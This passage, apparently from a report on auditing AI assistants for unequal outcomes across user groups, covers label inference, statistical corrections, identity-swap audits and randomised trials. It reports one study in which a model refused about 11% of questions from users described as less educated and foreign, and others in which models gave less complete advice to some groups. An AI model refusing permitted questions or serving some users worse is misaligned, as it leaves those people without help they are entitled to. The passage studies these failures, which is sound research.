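Researchers can also ask people to donate their chat histories and complete a questionnaire, which links each person's conversations to facts they reported about themselves. The privacy risk is much greater, since years of conversations may include details about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Donors are also unrepresentative, because people with the most sensitive conversations have the most reason to refuse.

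Inferring users' groups from their conversations needs no volunteers, but it profiles people who have not agreed to it and is easy to get wrong. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is to tell whether a user is under 18. A mention of homework may come from a parent or a teacher, and a story about school may be a memory. The paper's system therefore links each clue to the person writing, and it needs more than a single school term or family reference before it starts to estimate age. If it finds too little evidence, it puts the user in the adult class without verifying that they are an adult, so minors who reveal little about themselves would be classed as adults.

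Health is even harder to infer. In *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, Sehgal, Folk and colleagues (2026) concluded that their best language-based classifier for depressive symptoms was too weak to justify silently screening users. Only 34% of the people it flagged had symptoms that met the study's threshold, and it missed about half of the people whose symptoms did.

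### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already infers users' age group on a large scale. In January 2026 it began rolling out a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as account age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics users discuss.

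*ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically moved anyone it predicts to be under 18 to a version of ChatGPT with stricter rules, for example against romantic language. An adult moved by mistake can verify their age through an outside company, Persona, with a live selfie or a government identity document. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. But TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who had been moved to the teen version and worried that correcting the error would invade their privacy.

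OpenAI's announcement and help page give no error rates, though the help page says the system is "not perfect". The best available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The system reportedly classed about 12% of minors as adults at times. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so a 12% error rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version.

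In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers spent many days using accounts registered to adults. No account switched to the teen version, even after a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. This suggests that telling the assistant your age isn't enough to change the account's category. Test accounts may not resemble those of real teenagers, so the result doesn't establish how many teenagers the system misses.

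When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the teen version of ChatGPT. This is a sensible way to protect children, but it makes predicted age a less reliable label for research, because it puts adults whose age is uncertain in the teenage group. Any comparison of the two groups also mixes the effects of age with the effects of using different versions of ChatGPT.

Estimating users' ages from their voices also introduces errors. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested audio models on recordings of children under 13. The models classed the children as over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses. During the research, a provider replaced one model with a successor that refused almost every question about age. A monitoring team that relied on such a model could suddenly become unable to group users by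 age.

### What wrong labels do to a gap

Wrong labels usually make a gap look smaller, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. Suppose that 30% of group A and 20% of group B have a bad outcome, a true gap of 10 percentage points. Of the people an evaluator labels A, 80% truly belong to A, and of those labelled B, 90% truly belong to B. If the labelling errors are unrelated to outcomes, the evaluator will observe these rates:

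- Labelled A: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%
- Labelled B: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30% = 21%

The gap appears as 7 points. For the general case, let *a* be the share of people labelled A who truly are A, and *b* the share of people labelled B who truly are B. If the true averages are *A* and *B*, the observed gap is:

[*aA* + (1 − *a*)*B*] − [*bB* + (1 − *b*)*A*] = (*a* + *b* − 1)(*A* − *B*)

With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7. If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the labels carry no information and the observed gap is zero. An evaluator who knows both shares can divide the observed gap by the multiplier to recover the true gap, but this also enlarges the margin of error. An observed gap of 7 points, plus or minus 3, becomes 10 points, plus or minus 4.3.

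The shrinkage can be severe, as with the depression classifier. About a quarter of the participants had symptoms above the threshold, which implies that roughly 79% of the people the classifier did not flag were correctly classified. With *a* at 0.34 and *b* at 0.79, a 10-point gap would appear as about 1.3 points.

The formula uses the share of people in each labelled group who belong there, so the reported 12% error in age prediction, which is the share of minors the system missed, can't be used directly. The share who belong also depends on how many adults the system mistakes for minors. Suppose a service has 100 million minors and 900 million adults, and its system misses 12% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The teenage group would then contain 88 million minors and 45 million adults, so only 66% of its members would be minors, while almost 99% of the adult group would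 be adults. The multiplier would be about 0.65, mainly because of the 5% error, since adults outnumber minors nine to one.

None of this holds if the errors are related to outcomes, as they probably are when firms rely on customers to disclose vulnerability. FCA research on vulnerable customers found that most people got a good result when the firm knew their circumstances, but that people still faced barriers to disclosing them. The customers a firm has recorded as vulnerable may therefore be the ones it has already helped.

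Suppose a firm has 1,000 vulnerable customers and 1,000 others. Half of the vulnerable customers tell the firm and receive extra help:

| Customers | Number | Bad outcomes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable, told the firm | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Vulnerable, did not tell | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Not vulnerable | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |

The true rate of bad outcomes is 30% for vulnerable customers and 20% for others. But the firm's records show 20% for customers labelled vulnerable and 27% for everyone else, because the second group includes vulnerable customers who had not disclosed their vulnerability. The firm might therefore conclude that vulnerable customers do better than average.

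Labelling errors can also exaggerate a gap when they are related to outcomes. If an assistant identifies people as vulnerable only when they write about a crisis, the labelled group will contain the worst cases and omit vulnerable people who are doing well. An evaluator can detect either problem by taking a sample whose group membership and outcomes are both known and checking whether the mislabelled people fare differently from the rest of their group. The overall accuracy of the labels doesn't show this.

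### Inferring race from surname and address

Inferring which group people belong to caused a long dispute in US car lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, but its regulations generally bar car lenders from asking applicants their race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that enforces the Act, therefore estimated applicants' race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG).

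BISG starts with census figures on how people with a given surname divide between racial groups. It then adjusts them according to where the borrower lives:

P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the probabilities for all groups must add up to 100%. Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. A borrower with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to one in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and one in 40,000 of its white residents. A Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live there, so the even odds become four to one, an 80% probability that the borrower is Black. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each racial group.

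In December 2013 the CFPB and the Department of Justice used such estimates in a case against Ally, a large car lender that let dealers mark up interest rates. The agencies estimated that Black borrowers paid about 0.29 percentage points more in markup than similar white borrowers, with smaller gaps for Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Ally agreed to pay $80 million to borrowers and an $18 million penalty. Settlements with Fifth Third Bank and the finance arms of Honda and Toyota followed in 2015 and 2016.

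Critics tested BISG on mortgages, where lenders record race. A 2014 study by the consultancy Charles River Associates, commissioned by a lenders' trade association, found that the method overestimated the number of Black borrowers by 41%. When the researchers labelled people Black only if the probability was at least 80%, they found just 24% of the Black borrowers. The cut-off missed the other 76%, many of whom have common surnames or live in mixed neighbourhoods, but that figure is not the share of labels that were wrong.

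The CFPB avoided the cut-off by using the probabilities as weights, so a borrower with a 60% probability of being Black counted as 0.6 of a Black borrower. This does not remove the bias. In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen, Kallus and colleagues studied mortgage applications using location as the proxy for race. They found that cut-offs generally overstated the gap between groups, while weighting by probability tended to understate it. A cut-off selects people in highly segregated areas, who may face worse terms than other members of their group. The labelling errors are therefore related to the outcome, and the simple multiplier no longer applies.

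Lenders also argued that the CFPB had left out legitimate reasons for price differences. Because Ally settled, no court in that case decided whether the estimates were good enough.

In May 2018 Congress and President Trump revoked the CFPB's 2013 guidance on car lending but left the Act unchanged. The car-loan cases relied on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, and in November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from its rules under the Act. These measures made federal cases based on statistical gaps less likely, but they did not ban companies from using BISG to check their own results.

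An AI provider may have billing addresses for subscribers but not for free users, and American census tables are of little use for users in other countries. The people who use an assistant may also differ from their neighbours. Inferring people's race from details they supplied for payment would also be a considerable intrusion on their privacy. The provider could limit that intrusion by calculating only group totals and deleting the individual probabilities.

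### Groups nobody thought to define

The group that an assistant serves worst may be one that nobody thought to define in advance. Clustering is a way to search for such groups. An analyst describes each user with numbers, such as message length, the hours when they write and how often they rephrase a question. In a common version, an algorithm places several centres among the users and assigns each user to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

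The analyst can then compare outcomes across the clusters. A cluster with poor outcomes might consist of people who write short messages after midnight and ask the same question about welfare benefits three or four times. Someone would need to read a sample of the conversations, with suitable privacy protections, to find out what else those users have in common. They could be shift workers, people with poor literacy, or people whose claims the assistant keeps misunderstanding.

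The algorithm will produce clusters even if the users don't fall into natural groups, and changing the measurements or the number of centres will change the clusters. Some clusters will also look bad by chance. If an analyst divides 10,000 users into 50 clusters of 200, and every cluster has the same true rate of bad outcomes, 10%, the highest observed rate among the 50 will typically be about 15%.

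To check such a finding, the analyst should fix the rule that defines the cluster and apply it to users whose data was not used in the search. If the rate among these new users is about 10%, the original gap was probably due to chance. If it is still near 15% in a large enough sample, the analyst has found a group worth investigating, even if the group does not yet have a name.

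## When a gap between groups is evidence of harm

A group of users can have worse outcomes even when the assistant did not cause them. The group may have arrived with harder problems, or may even have gained more from the assistant than everyone else. To tell whether the assistant caused harm, an evaluator needs to know which kind of gap the figures measure.

### Raw, adjusted and benefit gaps

The raw gap is the difference in average outcomes between two groups. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains between members of the two groups who are alike in other relevant ways. The benefit gap is the difference between the two groups' average treatment effects, meaning how much the assistant helped each group on average.

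Suppose tenants use an assistant to help them recover a deposit. Some write in their first language and others in their second, and the second-language writers have more complex disputes:

| | First-language writers | Second-language writers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a simple dispute | 80% | 40% |
| Recovered the deposit, simple disputes | 70% | 65% |
| Recovered the deposit, complex disputes | 30% | 25% |
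| Recovered the deposit, all disputes | 62% | 41% |
| Would have recovered it without the assistant | 53% | 26% |
| Gain from the assistant | 9 points | 15 points |

The raw gap is 21 percentage points. The adjusted gap, which compares tenants with the same type of dispute, is 5 points. But the assistant helped second-language writers more. The benefit gap, which is the gap with the assistant minus the gap that would have existed without it, is 21 − 27 = −6 points.

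An assistant can also harm a group when outcomes are equal. Suppose 50% of each group recover their deposits, so the raw gap is zero. If 60% of one group would have recovered theirs without the assistant, it has lowered that group's recovery rate by 10 percentage points.

A provider can calculate the raw gap from outcome records alone. The adjusted gap also requires data on how the groups differ in other ways. The benefit gap is the hardest to measure because estimating treatment effects usually requires an experiment.

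### From a gap to a harm

Someone who argues that a gap shows a provider is harming a group has to establish three premises:

1. The gap is real.
2. Legitimate differences between the groups do not explain it.
3. The provider could reduce it at an acceptable cost.

The usual objection is that a gap arose by chance. An evaluator who makes 100 comparisons can expect about five to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level even if there are no true gaps. As with clusters, the evaluator can address this by repeating the comparison with new users, though that does not correct wrong group labels.

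People disagree more about which differences are legitimate. Most would accept comparing simple disputes with simple disputes. But also adjusting for how many messages each tenant sent could hide part of the harm, because second-language writers may need more messages when the assistant misunderstands them. A sensible rule is to adjust only for things settled before the user opened the assistant. This rule is harder to apply to users' knowledge and ways of asking, which also predate the conversation but which people expect a good adviser to cope with.

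The provider may argue that it can narrow the gap only by giving other users worse answers or by spending money that would help more people elsewhere. It may also have no influence over what causes the gap.

In this argument, "harm" covers both gaining less than other groups and being left worse off by the assistant. A group has a weaker complaint in the first case, and neither a raw nor an adjusted gap shows which has happened.

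### A lifetime of investment advice

Financial advice is a good test of these premises because small differences compound over decades. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write to an AI adviser and kept the prompts of 952, after screening out vague and AI-generated ones. Each person described their finances and asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest. The descriptions averaged just 43 words, and only 34% of people mentioned a dollar amount.

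The researchers then simulated 1,000 people who start work at 22 with no savings, retire at 65 and follow the advice of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 every year. Each simulated year has five steps:

1. The program notes the person's age, employment, income and savings.
2. It randomly picks a prompt by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
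3. GPT-5.2 replies in 200 words or fewer.
4. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the reply into dollar amounts for spending and for four types of asset: bonds and other safe savings, diversified share funds, individual shares, and other risky assets such as cryptocurrency.
5. The program randomly draws pay changes, job losses and investment returns, using a model fitted to US data, and updates the person's savings.

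In one example, a 26-year-old earns $68,810 and has $24,380 saved. The program picks a prompt from someone who wants to go out more without running down their savings. GPT-5.2 suggests an emergency fund, automatic investing and a separate account for fun. GPT-5 Mini converts this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving, with $12,445 of that going into share funds. After that year's returns, the person has $43,310.

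To compare groups, the researchers reran the simulation with one group's prompts at a time. They kept pay, job losses and investment returns the same, so any difference in wealth came from the prompts and GPT-5.2's replies to them.

| Whose prompts | Average wealth at 60 | Average share of wealth in equities | Total saved by 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions, compared with those who missed none | 4.1% lower | 1.64 points lower | Slightly higher |
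| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | 5.7% lower | Almost the same | 4.3% lower |
| Women, compared with men | 4.1% lower | 2.94 points lower | Almost the same |

Women and people with lower financial literacy ended up with less because GPT-5.2 advised them to put less into company shares. People new to AI advice ended up with less because the model advised them to save less.

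These are adjusted gaps, since the simulation gives both groups the same incomes, but they are not benefit gaps, because they don't show how much each group would gain by following the advice. A third of the survey respondents owned no shares, and their average equity share was about 30%, compared with about 65% for people in the main simulation. All the groups might therefore build more wealth by following the advice than they do now.

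A lower allocation to stocks isn't clearly a harm either. Stocks have higher average returns than bonds but can fall sharply. A woman who dislikes risk might reasonably accept 4.1% less wealth on average in exchange for smaller swings in her savings.

### Separating what users ask from how the assistant responds

A difference between groups can be supply-side, meaning the assistant answers the same request differently for different groups, or demand-side, meaning the groups ask for different things or describe their situations differently. In the survey, men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, while women wrote more about debt and safe savings products.

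To separate the two, Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender. They added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to each at random, regardless of who had written it, and ran the simulation again. They then estimated this equation:

*Y* = *β*D × (a woman wrote the prompt) + *β*S × (the label says "woman") + group average + error

*Y* is the recommended change that year in the share of wealth held in diversified share funds. The group average accounts for differences in age, income and employment. *β*D measures the effect of what women write, and *β*S measures the effect of the label on an otherwise identical prompt. The estimates, in percentage points, were:

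| | Labelled "man" | Labelled "woman" |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a man | 0 (baseline) | −0.54 |
| Written by a woman | −0.96 | −1.50 |

About two-thirds of the 1.50-point gap therefore came from demand and one-third from supply. Allowing for sampling error, the demand effect could be from about 0.67 to 1.25 points and the supply effect from 0.25 to 0.83. This split applies to a single year's advice, and we can't use it to divide the 4.1% gap in wealth at 60 between demand and supply.

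The researchers did the same for race and found no clear supply effect. Labelling a prompt "I am Black" instead of "I am White" changed the recommended share by 0.03 points, with a margin of error of about 0.35. For "I am Asian" the change was −0.16 points, with a similar margin, so an effect nearly as large as the one for gender is still possible. Developers may have trained their models to ignore explicit statements about race. Choukhmane and colleagues caution that a name or dialect might still affect the advice.

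The simulation assumes that everyone follows the advice exactly, every year, for life. Real users ignore some of it, and if one group ignores more, the real wealth gap could be larger or smaller than the simulated one. Each request also started a new conversation, but an assistant with memory might infer a user's gender from earlier ones. The overall pattern of advice was similar with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

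### Why no single answer shows the gap

A reader who saw only one of these replies would have no reason to object to it, because advice to hold 64% of one's savings in shares is as sensible as advice to hold 65%. The gap appears only when someone averages many replies.

Comparing one answer given to a man with one given to a woman doesn't help much, because the advice varies even when nothing about the user changes. When Choukhmane and colleagues submitted the same prompt five times, the recommended equity share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about 12 times the gender label's effect of 0.54 points. If that variation follows a bell curve, the "woman" would receive the higher share in about 48% of such comparisons. An evaluator testing one prompt would need roughly 2,300 answers under each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the label's effect.

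Even an expert grader will therefore miss a gap like this if they mark replies one at a time. An individual user can't discover it by asking again.

### Changing only the user's identity

Assigning gender labels at random is an example of an identity-swap audit. The auditor keeps the request the same, changes only what the assistant learns about the user, and compares many replies. If the replies differ by more than they do across repeated runs of the same prompt, the change of identity caused the difference.

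An early example is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on multiple-choice questions preceded by short user biographies. There were 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 about science. On the misconception questions, all three models were less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native English speaker. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. The researchers acknowledge that their biographies were caricatures and that people rarely introduce themselves this way. The models are also more than two years old.

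Names are a more realistic cue, since ChatGPT may know a user's name. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI studied fairness towards the person using the chatbot, rather than towards people an institution uses AI to judge, such as job applicants. They compared ChatGPT's responses to users with different names and found several subtle but systematic differences between groups. They used a language model to examine the responses, which helped protect users' privacy, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024).

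Auditors have since applied the method to more kinds of identity. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of economic guidance in India, uses 87 labels covering caste, religion, region, gender, disability and urban or rural location. The largest gaps in recent work are in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026), a collection of 31,734 replies from GPT-4o to invented Indian users who all asked for the same financial advice. GPT-4o also had to estimate each user's wealth, income and savings before and after following the advice. When the profiles did not mention caste or district, men ended up with 46.8% more than otherwise identical women in these estimates.

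Most of that gap existed before GPT-4o gave any advice. In thousands of rupees, the averages were:

| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 99.3 |
| After the advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 123.3 |
| Gain | 98.2 | 122.2 | 24.0 |

About four-fifths of the final difference came from GPT-4o assuming that the men started out richer. A real user could correct that assumption by stating their income, but one who didn't might get advice meant for someone poorer. A few very large estimates also raise the averages. The median final amount was 120,000 rupees for men and 100,000 for women, a gap of 20%.

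Mahajan also found differences by caste. Users from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, official categories of historically disadvantaged groups, ended up with about 114,000 and 113,000 rupees less, respectively, than users in the General category. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes to more than 70% of them, compared with 34% of General users. Those mentions could help people who qualify for the schemes, so a difference in content is not always a fault.

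The gender gap fell to 7.9% when the profiles named the user's district. Mahajan takes this as a sign that GPT-4o relies less on gender when given the user's location. But age could explain much of the fall. All the users in that test were 25, while the other users ranged from 18 to 70, and the median gap was only 6.7% among 25-year-olds whose profiles didn't name a district.

Auditors can change the language of a question as well as the user's identity. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, tested six models on the same questions about voting in ten US states, in English and Spanish. The models gave 900 answers in each language, and 71% of the English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones.

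Omissions accounted for about 64% of that drop. The Spanish answers more often left out a deadline, an accepted form of identification or the option of a provisional ballot, even though they were no shorter. Outdated or inaccurate answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. The models rejected false claims about elections almost equally well in both languages, so a test of misinformation alone would have missed the problem.

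The gap varied by model. Meta's Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%, and GPT-5.5 from 89% to 82%. The researchers asked each model 150 questions in each language and ran each question only once, so the margin of error on GPT-5.5's 7-point gap is about 8 points, and chance could explain it. The overall gap of 16 points is much too large to be due to chance. The researchers tested five of the models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps.

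### What identity swaps leave out

An identity-swap audit can't detect a demand-side gap because the auditor writes the same request for everyone. In the investment study, an audit using only the gender labels would have found the 0.54-point supply effect and missed the 0.96 points that came from differences in what men and women wrote. A developer could eliminate the supply effect and pass the audit while about two-thirds of the gap remained.

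The election study has a similar limit. Spanish-speaking voters might ask different questions than English-speaking voters do, or leave out a detail such as a recent move. If so, the real gap in what they learn could be larger or smaller than 16 points. Users in Bean and colleagues' medical trial also had trouble describing their symptoms, and a test with identical, fully written questions would not detect that kind of problem.

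To measure demand, evaluators need prompts written by real members of each group, like those Choukhmane and colleagues collected. They can then swap the group labels on those prompts to measure how much of any gap comes from supply.

### Adjusting for risk in motor insurance

A long dispute over UK car insurance shows how hard it can be to tell whether legitimate differences explain a gap. In 2022 the charity Citizens Advice analysed car insurance spending by more than 18,000 people who had come to it for help with debt. People of colour reported paying £250 a year more than white people, and the gap persisted after the charity adjusted for gender, age and income.

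Citizens Advice also carried out 649 mystery shops across eight postcodes. It reported that crime, deprivation, road accidents and population density could not account for the price differences between areas, and called the result an "ethnicity penalty". In 2024 the BBC collected thousands of quotes for an identical driver at different addresses, in effect an identity swap by postcode. Lunn (2024) reported in *Drivers pay a car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'* that quotes were a third higher in some areas with large ethnic-minority populations, even where accident and crime levels were similar.

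Insurers replied that they comply with equality law and do not use ethnicity to set prices, according to Motor Finance Online. Prices can still differ between ethnic groups, because a postcode can reveal much of the same information. The FCA cautioned insurers in 2018 that they might be discriminating if they relied on data that correlates with a protected characteristic, according to Insurance Post's *Citizens Advice sounds alarm on car insurance 'ethnicity penalty'*. The insurers' defence therefore depends on whether their prices reflect risk.

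The FCA had data that the charity lacked. In December 2025 it published *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, a study of 6.1 million policies by Barakov, Barrett and colleagues. The researchers linked each policy to census figures for a neighbourhood of 1,000 to 3,000 residents. They then adjusted for the insurer's predicted claims cost, the driver's age group, the type of policy and whether the area was urban or rural.

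| Area | Residents from ethnic minorities | Average premium | Difference left after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

In Luton the difference fell from almost £300 to £28 after adjustment, so predicted claims and the other factors accounted for about nine-tenths of the gap. Barakov and colleagues could not identify the cause of the remaining £28, which might reflect overheads or risks missing from their data. The FCA concluded that differences in risk "overwhelmingly explained" the differences in price.

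The adjustment relies on the insurers' own predictions. If an insurer overestimated claims in Luton, its premiums would match the inflated prediction, and the analysis would count the overcharge as risk. The researchers checked the predictions against actual claims and found a fairly constant difference across most areas. But 53% of the figures for actual claims were missing or zero, so they could not rerun the main analysis with real costs. The study also used the ethnic makeup of neighbourhoods because it did not measure the ethnicity of individual drivers.

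This evidence makes a large penalty unrelated to risk unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. An AI provider would face the same circularity if it used its own model to rate the difficulty of users' requests, then adjusted their outcomes for that difficulty. The model might rate a request as difficult because it had misunderstood it.

Explaining a gap doesn't show that it is acceptable. UK insurers may charge young drivers more if the difference reflects risk, and customers aged 17 to 24 pay £1,019 on average. Whether people should pay more for living in an area with more crime is a political question that can't be resolved by better statistical adjustment.

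### Whether a provider is responsible for what users ask

A provider controls supply-side differences because its system produces them. Its responsibility for demand-side differences is less clear. If women ask about safe savings products because they prefer them, an assistant that recommended more shares would override their wishes. Schools, employers and families also influence what people know about money, and a software company can't undo all of that influence.

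The argument for holding an assistant responsible is that people seek advice partly because they don't know what to ask. Two users may ask for a "safe" place for their savings, one because she needs the money next year and the other because he has never heard of a diversified fund. Giving both the same answer would respect her preference but leave him unaware of diversified funds. A human adviser would ask each of them when they expected to need the money.

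To test the effect of better information, Choukhmane and colleagues replaced users' prompts with a structured one that listed the person's finances in full and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser. With this prompt, fewer of the recommended savings rates were round numbers, and the simulated people cut their spending less after losing a job. Their investments still drifted with the market instead of being rebalanced.

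Using one standard prompt for everybody also removes demand-side differences, but the structured prompt assumed that each person was single with no dependants, and it gave users no way to mention their own worries. A provider could instead let people write freely and then ask about anything important they had left out, such as debts or dependants, without knowing anyone's gender. Hua and colleagues found that a short instruction was enough to make medical assistants ask questions before answering, though not always the right ones.

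A provider has a fairly strong responsibility for gaps that the assistant could close by asking users a few good questions. Its responsibility is weaker if the groups still choose differently after the assistant explains their options, since the remaining gap may reflect what they want. Providers can distinguish these cases by testing the questions on real users and measuring how much of the gap disappears.

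### Closing a gap by making people worse off

A provider that aims to reduce a gap can do so by harming the group that was doing well, which philosophers call levelling down. The simplest way to eliminate the 16-point gap in election answers would be to make the English answers as incomplete as the Spanish ones. This would leave many English-speaking voters worse informed without helping any Spanish-speaking voters.

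The investment case is less obvious. GPT-5.2 already advised people aged 25 to 45 to hold less in stocks than the researchers' economic model, which generally favours holding a lot of stocks early in life. Equalising the advice by recommending less in stocks to men would move them further from that benchmark without helping women. Recommending more to women would move them closer to it, but also expose them to larger losses.

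To detect levelling down, evaluators should report each group's outcomes alongside the gap. Suppose a developer is choosing between three updates to an assistant that currently helps 80% of group A and 60% of group B:

| Version | Group A helped | Group B helped | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Update 1 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Update 2 | 88% | 70% | 18 points |
| Update 3 | 78% | 72% | 6 points |

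Update 1 has the smallest gap but is the worst choice, because it helps nobody and harms group A. Update 2 is better for both groups than the current version, although the gap hardly changes. Update 3 is best for group B but leaves group A 2 points worse off. If group A makes up 90% of users, update 3 also lowers the overall share of people helped, from 78% to 77.4%. Someone who gives priority to the worse-off might still prefer it, but update 2 would help the most people.

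Reducing one group's advantage helps others when they are competing for the same thing. If an assistant writes much better job applications for native English speakers, other applicants may lose interviews to them. Removing the advantage would then return some of those interviews. Election information is different, because giving one voter a correct answer doesn't take anything away from another.

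If an insurer had to charge the same premium everywhere, drivers in Luton would pay less and drivers in lower-risk areas would pay more. The FCA prefers to reduce the cost of claims, for example from theft and repairs, which could lower premiums in Luton without raising them elsewhere.

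## Experiments that show who gains and who loses

To estimate how much an assistant helped or harmed a group of users, evaluators need to know how those users would have fared without it. Users can't reliably judge this themselves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a trial by the research organisation METR in which 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks. The developers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by about 20%. The tools had actually made them 19% slower, though newer tools may well save developers time.

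Evaluators can measure an assistant's effect by randomly choosing who gets it. The two groups will then be alike on average in income, health, motivation and everything else, including things nobody measured. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the assistant caused the difference. Comparing people before and after they start using an assistant is misleading, because a man who starts in the week he loses his job will probably be better off six months later anyway. Comparing users with non-users is also misleading, because people choose whether to use an assistant and those who do may differ from those who don't.

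The result also depends on what the comparison group receives. A trial can show whether the assistant helps by comparing it with non-use. Comparing two versions shows only which one is better, so if each lowers users' wellbeing by 3 points, the trial will find no difference.

### Designs open to a provider

The most direct design is to recruit people who don't use the assistant and give a random half of them access. Bean and colleagues' medical trial and Bastani and colleagues' school trial both used random assignment. Random assignment is hard to maintain outside a classroom or laboratory because people in the comparison group can use a rival product, which makes the estimated effect smaller than the true effect of use.

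A provider can withhold one feature more easily than the whole assistant. For example, it might leave memory switched off for a random 1% of users and compare them with everyone else after six months. This takes little work and can reveal the slow effects of memory, but not those of the assistant as a whole. It also raises a question of consent, especially if the withheld feature is likely to protect people.

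In a staggered release, everyone eventually gets the feature, but in random order, and the users still waiting serve as the comparison group. The comparison ends when the last users get the feature, so a short release can't reveal harms that take a year to develop.

Randomised encouragement leaves everyone free to choose. Imagine that a provider emails a tutorial to a random half of its inactive account holders. Half of those who receive it then use the assistant, compared with 20% of the others, and their average score on a later test is 1.5 points higher. Because the email changed the behaviour of only 30% of recipients, the estimated effect on those people is:

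1.5 ÷ (0.50 − 0.20) = 5 points

This calculation assumes that the email affects scores only by getting people to use the assistant, and that it discourages nobody from using it. The result applies to people whom an email can persuade, who may differ from those who would use the assistant anyway and those who never would. The design also needs many participants, because diluting an effect to 30% of its size multiplies the number of people needed to detect it by about 11 (1 ÷ 0.3²).

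### Kenyan businesses

Treatment effects are heterogeneous when they differ in size or direction between users or groups. Evaluators estimate the average effect within each group, and they should define the groups using characteristics they measured before the experiment began.

A trial in Kenya shows that an average effect can hide large differences between groups of users. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food stalls and internet cafés. They randomly gave about half of them a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp that answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received business training guides. The researchers surveyed everyone four times over about two months and combined revenue and profit into a single index.

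The average effect was close to zero, at 0.05 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. A standard deviation measures how widely results vary, and researchers use it to compare effects on different scales. The researchers had also planned to compare businesses that performed above and below the median before the trial. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that the weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while the stronger ones may have done more than 15% better.

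The evidence for the loss is stronger than the evidence for the gain. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as large as the one observed if there were no true effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Otis and colleagues report in their online appendix that the p-values, corrected for the number of tests, are 0.02 for the weaker businesses' loss and 0.09 for the stronger businesses' gain.

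Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. The average owner received nearly two dozen suggestions. Weaker owners were especially likely to follow generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can reduce revenue or raise costs. Stronger owners picked more specific changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a car-wash detergent that customers wanted. This explanation comes from exploratory analysis of messages and survey answers, so it is less certain than the difference in results. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that users "need expertise as a complement to AI access", and suggested that human coaches might help provide it.

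### Education gaps in Argentina

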